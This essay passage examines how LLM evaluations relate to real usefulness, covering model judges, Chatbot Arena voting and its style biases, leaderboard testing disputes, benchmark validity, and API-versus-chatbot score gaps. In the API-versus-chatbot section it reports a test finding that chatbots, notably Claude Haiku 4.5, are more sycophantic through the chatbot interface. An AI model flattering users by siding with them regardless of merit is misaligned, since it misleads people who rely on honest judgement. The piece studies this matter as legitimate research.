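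Model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three ways of getting models to reason about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model judges all ranked the three in the same order, but their scores for individual cases correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average scores of three human annotators. Noise in the human scores may account for part of this, since the annotators' agreement on one criterion was just 0.09. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, the scores of nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967, so noise among the raters is unlikely to explain any large gap between them and a judge.

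A judge that imitated human raters perfectly would still reproduce the problems with their ratings, including unequal steps between scores and the omission of rare disasters that no one sees. Its ratings would also depend on which humans it imitated. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges against three experts per answer, cautions that its North American annotators may have brought their own cultural and linguistic perspectives.

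*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares model judges' scores with ratings that three experts and five crowdworkers had given the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A judge 64 times larger didn't close the gap. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, but the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. This judge could help a company predict which summaries its readers would rate highly if they resemble the experts, but it would be almost no help if they resemble the crowdworkers.

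## What do head-to-head votes between chatbots measure?

People use rating scales differently, so evaluators often just ask which of two answers is better. The best-known test of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is now called Arena.

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose votes over scores because it is hard to get so many people to follow one set of grading rules.

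### From votes to scores

Ranking models by how often they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, the method that UtilityBench used to turn judges' comparisons of questions into costs. Each model has a score *ξ*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*ξ*_B − *ξ*_A))

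A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena then publishes them on a larger scale, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If A leads by *d* points:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 70-point lead over another wins about 60% of the votes between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−70/400)) is about 0.60. This excludes ties and votes that both answers are bad.

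Leads at the top are now much smaller than that. In the ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Neon third with 1513 and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503. By the formula, Carbon should beat Neon 52% of the time and Fable 53% of the time. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) showed that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The old and new top models were both versions of GPT-4, so a buyer would have lost little by choosing either.

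A single score also hides differences between tasks. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations. Its overall lead therefore depends on what Arena's visitors ask.

### What a vote leaves out

Every vote counts the same, however much the voter cares. If 70% of voters prefer chatbot A and 30% prefer chatbot B, A leads by 400 × log₁₀(70/30), or about 147 points, on the Elo scale.

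Now suppose the 70% like A only slightly better, for its wording, and each gains 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B. A serves the other 30% badly, and each loses 10 units. The average change from choosing A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so B has the higher average utility. If those 30% each lost only 0.1 units, A would have the higher average utility, but its lead would still be 147 points.

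This last step assumes that benefits can be compared between people, which Arrow denied. But the same thing can happen with one person, who might slightly prefer A on 70% of their questions and still prefer B overall because they find A's other answers disastrous.

Votes also don't reflect price, since visitors use the models for free. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any of the predictions about votes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model's answers are good enough for anyone's purposes.

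### The case for votes

Arena's users write new prompts every day, so a model can't do well just by having seen a fixed set of test questions in training. By January 2024, Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in more than 100 languages, though 77% of the conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts into 600 topics, and the largest topic held only 1% of them. But they expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, so the prompts may not reflect how other people use chatbots.

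Comparisons also seem to hold up better over time than judgments of whether an answer is acceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For 14 pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. People seem to have become harder to please as better models appeared, without changing their minds about which model was better. This is much as prospect theory would suggest if better models raised people's reference points. Harder prompts could explain some of the rise, which Chen and colleagues could not fully check because they had difficulty labels but not the prompts themselves.

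Votes also agree fairly well with expert judgement. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to rejudge battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with one another 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

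The two student experts also found a larger advantage for GPT-4-Turbo than the voters did. It beat Llama-2-13b 81% of the time according to voters, and 87% or 89% according to the experts. On Arena's scale, those win rates correspond to leads of about 250 points for the voters and 330 or 370 for the experts. This was an easy test because the models were far apart in quality, and agreement might be lower for models as close as today's leaders.

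### Do voters reward accuracy?

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated what affects votes using 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how often an average voter would choose one answer over another that differed in only one respect:

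| First answer | Second answer | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 | Accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 | Accuracy of 7 | 57% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | Average length | 60% |

Accuracy had the largest effect overall, but mostly because voters reject very poor answers. They are much less sensitive to the difference between mostly and fully correct answers, which may matter a great deal to someone asking about a medicine. Extra length had about the same effect on votes as a 70-point lead.

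Fradkin and colleagues also estimated that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. That figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. The judge's mistakes could also make voters seem less interested in accuracy than they are. A second model sorted a sample of the answers into low, middling and high accuracy, and it agreed with the judge on about 81% of them.

Voters often can't spot an error without looking something up. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 responses from conversations that people had rated. Of these, 12 made factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is too small to estimate how often people miss errors, but it suggests that whether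 they notice them depends heavily on what they already know.

Readers may also object more to errors of style than to errors of fact. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Surge AI, a data vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If all of these votes were choices between two answers, random choices would have agreed with Surge AI slightly more often than the voters did. This is hard to reconcile with the graduate students' agreement of at least 73%, unless Surge AI's sample was unusually difficult or its standards were very different.

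### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024, Arena published a version of its ranking that corrects for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ξ*_A − *ξ*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + …))

Each *z* is a difference between the two answers, such as how many more headings A's has, and each *γ* is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. For length, the calculation starts by dividing the difference by the combined length, because 20 extra tokens are much more noticeable in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or about 0.33. The scores *ξ* then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

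Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the analysis and found that very positive answers, meaning enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones, beat neutral answers 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Length still mattered much more than tone in the full analysis. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any other. The tone labels don't show whether a model agreed with a user's mistaken views, so they can't separate friendliness from sycophancy.

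Voters on a French site show similar tastes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. After accounting for which model wrote an answer, its length and other features, they found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. That equals about 18 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between first and third place in November. The association with bold text was much weaker when people exchanged several messages with the models before voting. Answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds of winning.

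Correcting for style can change a ranking drastically. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

But the corrected ranking isn't necessarily closer to what helps people. A longer answer may contain a step the reader needed, and headings may make that step easier to find, so the correction can leave out part of the answer's utility. It does remove a bias when bold text only makes a wrong answer look authoritative. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting for formatting brought the ranking closer to benchmark results, and found no clear change. For 38 models, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of capability, was 0.72 before the correction and 0.70 after. To find out whether style helps readers or only sways their votes, researchers would need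 to show people the same content in different styles and measure how well they understand or use it.

### Llama 4 and private testing

Developers can study what wins votes and train their models to do it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered a special version of one of the models, Maverick, in Arena. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the version that the public could download. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that the released model ranked "further down" because it had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its place on the leaderboard would have received a different model from the one people had voted for. The special version also ranked lower when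 Arena corrected for tone.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured large developers. A developer could test many versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. The researchers analysed 2 million battles and found that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

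Testing several versions of a model and choosing the highest score can raise that score by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average. In its reply, Arena estimated a similar boost of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It rejected simulated boosts of 100 points or more because they depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It also said the effect fades as new votes arrive. A boost of 11 points changes the chance of winning a vote by less than two percentage points, but it could move a model up several places at the top of the current leaderboard.

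Arena also argued that testing helps developers find their best model, as a good benchmark should. That defence works only to the extent that the models that win more votes are also more useful. A developer who tests 27 styles of answer and keeps the most popular one may gain votes without making the model more accurate, and new votes won't remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues' second complaint was that developers whose models appear more often can collect more prompts and votes, and so learn more about what voters like. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

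Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That is a fair objection, but it would be surprising if training on visitors' prompts didn't help a model win those visitors' votes. Arena also accused the paper of undercounting open models, which Arena put at 40.9% of the total. The disagreement is mostly about classification, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

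Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously has only a preliminary score until it gets enough new votes after release. A developer that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also lists the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had removed 205 without notice. But it hasn't adopted their two main proposals, to publish every score and to set a fixed limit on private versions. Developers can still test several versions, see the results privately and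 receive conversation data from the tests.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning $100 million a year. This income gives Arena a reason to protect its reputation, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

### Narrower rankings and new signals

Arena now publishes many rankings besides the overall one. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* explains that Arena Expert, which began in November 2025, includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Other rankings cover particular occupations, or tasks such as web search, document analysis and building complete web applications. A lawyer can therefore look at votes on questions closer to their own, from people who may be better at spotting mistakes. But the narrower rankings still give a slight preference the same weight as a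 strong one.

Other arenas specialise further. In Copilot Arena, programmers compare suggestions inside their own coding software, and SciArena covers questions about scientific papers. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare complete data science reports and give reasons for their votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a platform where users compare answers during ordinary conversations and then get a suggestion to switch to the model they preferred. The platform corrects for loading time as well as style, since people may prefer an answer partly because it arrived sooner. Like correcting for length, this can remove something that users value.

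Since March 2026, Arena has also collected votes during ordinary use by turning 10% of conversations with a single model into battles between two. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both.

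In June 2026, Arena also launched Agent Arena, which ranks agents partly by users' actions, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or asking the agent to try again. These signals can mislead too. One of them, steerability, originally measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena changed the calculation in September so that getting things right the first time also counts. A download may show more commitment than a vote, but people can download a report before noticing that its figures are wrong.

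## Do benchmarks test what people use models for?

Visitors to Arena choose their own prompts, but a benchmark's makers choose its questions, which may have little to do with what people ask models. Several large studies have now recorded what people ask, so we can compare that with what benchmarks test.

### What people ask for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied about 1.1 million conversations that adults had on personal ChatGPT plans between May 2024 and June 2025. They took one message from each and had a language model sort it by topic, so no researcher read the messages. By the end of the period, the main topics were:

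| Topic | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, health |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, emails, translation |
| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Multimedia | 7% | Creating or analysing images |
| Technical help | 5% | Programming, mathematics, data analysis |

About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text that the user had supplied.

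Few well-known benchmarks resemble this kind of use. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, used six tests: school science questions (ARC), school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the most likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). None of them tests whether a model can improve someone's covering letter. Tutoring made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages over the whole period. A science test checks some of the knowledge a tutor needs, but not whether a pupil would understand the explanation.

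Newer rankings are somewhat closer to real use. Artificial Analysis's main index includes knowledge work, but coding and science still make up half of it. Programming made up only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages.

That mismatch depends heavily on whose use we count. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023), coding made up 19.9% of requests in conversations that people had chosen to share online, and the paper judged that coding benchmarks matched real use. The news site The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of Claude use in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) later sorted conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what Claude produced. Explanations accounted for 17%, documents and reports for 15%, guidance for 11%, and code and other technical work for about a sixth.

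Some of these differences come from what each company leaves out of its data. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to specialised coding tools. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the figures probably underrepresent business and technical use.

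A task's share of usage also depends on whether we count conversations or tokens. Anthropic found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. If we count tokens, an app therefore counts at least 15 times as much as an explanation. Neither unit measures benefit. Someone might ask for forty recipes in a year and ask once about a worrying lump, and the question about the lump could matter more than all the recipes.

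Use also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, classified between 55.0% and 63.7% of conversations as personal. Health and wellness was the leading personal topic in all four countries. The next most common personal uses were creative writing and current affairs in Nigeria, religious questions and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil.

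Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 conversations and found that 33% were about writing and 14.7% were requests for practical guidance, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance in OpenAI's global data. The difference may have little to do with Australia, because the Australian data came from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to share their conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets skew towards casual use, while AI companies' published analyses often focus on questions the companies chose. But Ma and colleagues classified most of the Australian conversations as work, which they defined to include study, so not all public datasets skew towards casual use.

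### How benchmark makers choose their questions

Even a benchmark that doesn't try to match everyday use should measure the ability it names. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed whether benchmarks do this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences up to 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts then read. They kept the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark and answered 21 questions about each. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 after correcting for chance.

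Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522).

Benchmark makers often chose questions for convenience. 12.3% of benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% partly relied on such data. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined set of tasks. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take AIME without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

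Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone needs, while 28.5% used only tasks invented for the test. 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the key. Exact matching works for questions with one short answer, but not for tasks such as editing a letter, which can be done well in many ways.

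The review counts every benchmark equally, however many developers use it. It also leaves out tests that companies published without a conference paper, and anything from 2025 or later. It is therefore better evidence of how researchers have usually built benchmarks than of the quality of the few that buyers now use to choose models.

A deeper objection is that no set of questions could measure general ability. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compared such tests to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover, a puppet, walks through rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The argument against general benchmarks has roughly three steps:

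1. A benchmark is a finite set of items that particular people collected in a particular context.
2. If it measured general ability, its makers would have chosen the tasks systematically, for instance from a theory of what that ability consists of. In practice they mostly used what was available.
3. So a high score doesn't justify a claim about language understanding or vision in general.

Raji and colleagues made this case against GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, but they don't reject benchmarks altogether. In the 1960s, buyers used benchmark programs to choose computers, and in the 1980s researchers began competing on shared tests of practical tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation. Raji and colleagues think these tests worked because people could check whether they reflected the job in question. By that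 standard, reasoning is a poor thing to test on its own, because people don't generally buy a model just to reason, yet it was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review.

### Finding the questions that match one use

A practitioner could instead ignore a benchmark's title and look for individual questions that match the job. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this. The practitioner describes a use in ordinary words. A language model writes three sample questions for it, the tool finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, and another model removes the clearly irrelevant ones.

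A model that graded the tool's results rated 89% of the items returned for broad subjects, such as law, as at least partly relevant, compared with 56% for specific requests, such as tips for winter gardening. Diddee and colleagues suggest that benchmarks contain few items for such specific uses.

They also tested what happens when one detail of a request changes. The table shows the share of returned items that the grading model considered fully relevant:

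| "Write a function in…" | Relevant | "Write a story" in the genre of… | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.7% | Fantasy | 75.9% |
| C++ | 74.1% | Science fiction | 67.9% |
| Rust | 47.8% | Mystery | 65.4% |
| JavaScript | 34.6% | Romance | 62.5% |
| Java | 28.6% | Horror | 58.3% |
| Go | 10.0% | Historical fiction | 51.7% |

A company that writes its software in Go would be relying mostly on evidence about other languages. This may not matter much if models that are good at Python are also good at Go, but the benchmarks contain too little Go to check.

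A simple keyword search showed the same pattern, so the tool probably didn't cause the gaps. The percentages are less certain because they depend on a language model's judgement. Ten practitioners checked some of the model's other verdicts, making 4,260 judgements about 71 uses. Their average ratings were mostly close to the model's, but for one group of uses they averaged 0.58 out of 1, compared with the model's 0.88. For three of the five groups, they checked only the ten uses on which the tool had done best.

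Diddee and colleagues then asked whether models rank in the same order on different sets of questions about the same subject. For each use where people had confirmed that the items the tool found were relevant, they compared the rankings of eight models on those items and on an established test. The two rankings agreed for some uses and were nearly reversed for others. For example, the models that did best on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism came close to last when they had to choose the continuation of a passage about the religion.

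Some of these reversals happened because two tests used the same label for different skills. One test of "solving puzzles" asked how many objects to the right of a pencil weren't gold, while another included a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword. Practitioners who read the test items can see which test is closer to the work they need a model to do. The reversals don't show which ranking is right. All eight models were also mid-sized, so the strongest models may behave differently.

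### Whose spelling, dates and units

A benchmark can also test a task that people use models for without reflecting those people's needs. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes source users, who supply a benchmark's content, from target users, whose needs the score is meant to reflect. For a medical benchmark, the source users might be the people who wrote a licensing exam, and the target users might be doctors in several countries.

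An audit of 16 resources searched 11 text benchmarks for four kinds of clue to a text's origin: spelling ("color" or "colour"), date formats, time formats ("7 pm" or "19:00") and units (miles or kilometres). American conventions made up most of the matches in every benchmark, from 62.4% in MedQA, a medical test, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA.

Those shares apply only to the clues found, and many questions contain none. In TruthfulQA, 7.6% of items contained a clue, compared with 78.1% in DROP, a test of reading comprehension. When Nayeem and Rafiei left out spelling, American conventions still made up the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but not in ARC-Challenge, MedQA or MMLU-Pro.

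Such conventions can affect scores. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers to DROP questions and changed only the spelling or the format of the date or time. The official exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, and a more lenient score that credits each matching word fell to 77.2%. On TruthfulQA, the main measures of correctness didn't change.

The effect on a real model's DROP score is probably much smaller, because the experiment used only answers that had an alternative form, and a model that answers from a passage will usually copy the passage's spelling. The experiment's margin of error was also wide, and the fall could plausibly be from 36 to 92 points.

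The audit's finding about documentation seems more important. All 16 resources gave usable information about where their content came from, but none gave usable information about the people and settings their scores were meant to represent. A practitioner therefore has to guess whether a score applies to their users. The guess may be safe in many subjects, such as arithmetic, which is the same everywhere. It's riskier for questions about law or public services. Ma and colleagues found that when Australian users mentioned their country, they often asked about its laws, regulators and schools. A model could know the American equivalents well and still give these users bad advice.

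### The chatbot and the model behind it

Evaluators usually test models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts to a model directly. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, choose different settings or process the answer before showing it.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. They used nine benchmarks, including a shortened set of 858 questions from the six Open LLM Leaderboard tests. They asked each question five times, in a new chat each time, and sent it to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other so that an update in between was unlikely to affect the results.

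All seven systems scored lower through the chatbot, by 3.4 percentage points on average. Their answers were also less consistent, in that a system that got a question right on one attempt was slightly more likely to get it wrong on another.

The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which used posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. Each post had a second version with the roles reversed, so a model that sided with the writer both times was being sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse on this test through the chatbot than through the API. Someone who chose the model based on its API score could therefore have found the chatbot much more sycophantic than they expected.

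Outside evaluators can't easily correct for the gap. When Wang and colleagues added copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions that had circulated online to the API prompts, the average size of the gap, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings didn't reliably remove it either.

The study shows that an API score can overestimate or underestimate the chatbot's score by several points, depending on the test. It doesn't show that people get worse answers from the chatbot than they would from the API. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers turned off web search and other tools where they could, and told Gemini not to search. Ordinary users have those tools, which probably help with factual questions. The companies also don't reveal exactly which model answers in the chatbot, so some of the gap may come from comparing two slightly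 different models.

### The case for tests that don't resemble use

A test can predict who will be good at a job without resembling the job. An airline could use puzzles about rotating shapes to select trainee pilots if the people who did well on the puzzles went on to fly well.

ImageNet supports this defence. Few people needed software that could sort photographs into its categories. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network easily beat every other method on ImageNet in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, the approach behind today's language models. In the article's interview, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

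ImageNet may be an unusually successful case, though. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. ImageNet also helped researchers choose between methods that differed widely, while practitioners today have to choose between products that are much more alike.

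Benchmark designers also have a good reason to neglect common requests. If every leading model can write a decent recipe, adding a thousand recipe requests to a test would raise all the scores without changing the order. Hard questions in science and programming are rarer in daily use, but they reveal differences between models. Usage records are also an incomplete guide because people stop asking for things that models do badly, so a benchmark built only from today's requests would miss tasks that people would gladly hand over to a better model. Neglecting common requests is justified only where the models are equally good, which someone has to test first. It isn't justified for sycophancy, where Wang and colleagues found large differences on an everyday kind of request.

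Another defence of benchmarks is that their rankings could be right even if their scores are wrong for a practitioner's own work. If every chatbot scored exactly 3.4 points below its API, for example, the ranking would be the same, and the gap would not matter to someone choosing between them.

For each benchmark, Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of the seven systems through the API with their ranking through the chatbot. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but lost by 88.3% to 89.0% through the chatbot. Each correlation rests on only seven systems, so the exact figures could easily change, but it makes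 sense that rankings hold up better when scores are far apart.

Broader comparisons fit this pattern. Votes on the French arena, which covers models of varying quality, agreed fairly well with Epoch AI's index of capabilities, even though the voters wrote their own prompts. A benchmark may therefore help a practitioner draw up a shortlist but be of little help in choosing from it. This limitation matters only if the shortlisted models differ in how well they do what the practitioner needs. The reversals that Diddee and colleagues found suggest that models with similar overall scores can differ a lot on a particular job.

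Agreement between a benchmark and a vote also doesn't show that either predicts benefit. Showing that requires comparing scores with how much the models help people, which researchers have begun to do in trials. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 31.2% of the papers took the smaller step of comparing their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

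## Do models with higher benchmark scores help people more?

Soergel argued that a system's utility is the improvement it makes to people's work. If so, the most direct way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with a model, without one, or with a weaker one, and then compare the results. Trials in medicine, software and office work have found effects ranging from large benefits to slight harm, and models' test scores haven't reliably predicted which effect a trial would find.

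A model with a high score can fail to help for two reasons. The benchmark may not measure the job, in which case the model would do the job badly even on its own. Or the model may do the job well alone but badly with a person, who has to describe the problem, read the answer and decide what to do with it. A trial may also be out of date, and newer models may help more than the one it tested.

### Medical exams and patient records

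Researchers usually test medical models on exam questions. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on such models from the previous five years and found that 60% relied on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most common was MedQA, whose multiple-choice questions come from the US medical licensing exam.

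One study used patient records from a large academic medical centre to check whether MedQA scores predict clinical performance. The right answer to each exam question was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, the study found ten patients whose doctors had recorded that drug or diagnosis in their plan, and tested whether models could reach the same decision from the patient's notes.

| Model | Right on MedQA | Right on patient cases | Right on patient cases linked to questions it got right |
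|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two scores as modest. Across these seven models, the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06, which is close to zero, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. A hospital that chose by MedQA score would have picked PMY MedLlama over Llama 3, even though Llama 3 scored 12 points higher on the patient cases.

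The last column is about nine points higher on average than the one before it, which means that models were right more often on cases linked to exam questions they had answered correctly. Llama 3, for example, was right on 56% of these cases, which implies that it was right on only about 39% of the others. So the exam does measure something about what a model knows, even though it was a poor guide to which model to use.

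Some of the drop from exam to records has simple causes. Exam questions list possible answers and leave out irrelevant detail, while doctors' notes do neither. GPT-4 also often gave no answer to the real cases, which may reflect caution more than lack of knowledge. The exam questions and records were only roughly matched, since two patients with the same diagnosis can need quite different reasoning. But the models worked alone in both parts of the study, so the drop can't be due to how people used them.

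### Would anyone accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) and passes if the changed program passes the project's own automated tests.

In practice, a project's maintainers decide which patches to merge, or add to the program, and they care about more than the tests. METR (March 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models and 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them at the time.

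METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

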